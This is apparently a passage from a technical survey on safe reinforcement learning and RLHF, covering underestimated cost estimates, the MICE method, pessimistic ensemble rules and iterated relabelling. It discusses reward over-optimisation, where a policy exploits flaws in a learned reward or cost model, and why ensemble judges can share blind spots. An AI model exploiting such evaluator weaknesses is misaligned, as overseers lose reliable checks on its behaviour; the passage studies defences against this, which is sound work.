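Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared such estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training, both in constrained policy optimisation and in a Lagrangian method. A tester can make the same comparison. If the measured cost is above the budget but the algorithm's estimate is below it, the fault is in the estimate, not the oracle's labels.

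Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost for states that resemble them. Before scaling, this cost is the square root of a sum in which each nearby stored state contributes ξ/(l² + ξ), where l is its distance from the current state and ξ is 0.001. A stored state therefore contributes 1 at distance 0 but only about 0.09 at distance 0.1. The algorithm raises the weight of the extra cost when its cost estimates are too low, lowers it when they are too high, and lets it fade as training goes on. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than with other methods, with comparable performance. But MICE can add the extra cost only near states where the agent has already violated the constraint.

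### Ensembles and pessimism

An algorithm can use several cost models instead of one and combine their outputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules for doing this from earlier work on learned rewards: take the average, take the worst value, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. With costs, the worst value is the highest, and the algorithm adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

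Suppose three models give a harmful response costs of −3, −2 and 2, where anything above 0 counts as harmful. The response passes if judged by the average cost, −1, but fails if judged by the highest. The variance is 4.7, and adding half of it to the average gives 1.3, so the response fails under that rule too. If all three models gave it −3, it would pass under all three rules.

That last case is the main weakness of ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially with noisy labels. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this partly to the models all having started from the same language model. Jev's errors overlap with those of other judges, which suggests that even separately built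 models may not differ enough.

Taking the worst value can reduce performance because it is so conservative, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. The penalty for disagreement is easier to adjust. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a standard Lagrangian method severely underestimated future costs and often broke the constraint. Its algorithm uses a similar rule to correct this, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost estimate. With estimates of 8, 10 and 12 and a multiple of 2, the algorithm assumes a cost of 13.3 instead of 10.

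### Relabelling as the policy changes

New labels on the current policy's behaviour can correct errors that all the models share, provided the labels come from a better source. The Atari researchers repaired their Road Runner classifier this way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated relabelling for learned rewards. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. Much smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against them. Each round used new responses to 1,000 instructions, and most versions of the experiment had eight training runs.

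Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the improvement became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four with every method. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

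In every round, the labeled responses come from the previous round's policy, so the final policy is trained against a cost model that was not trained on its responses. A statistical test on the learned cost, like the one in HC-RLHF, cannot solve this problem because it relies on the same model. Someone has to label a fresh sample of the final policy's responses before the policy is deployed.
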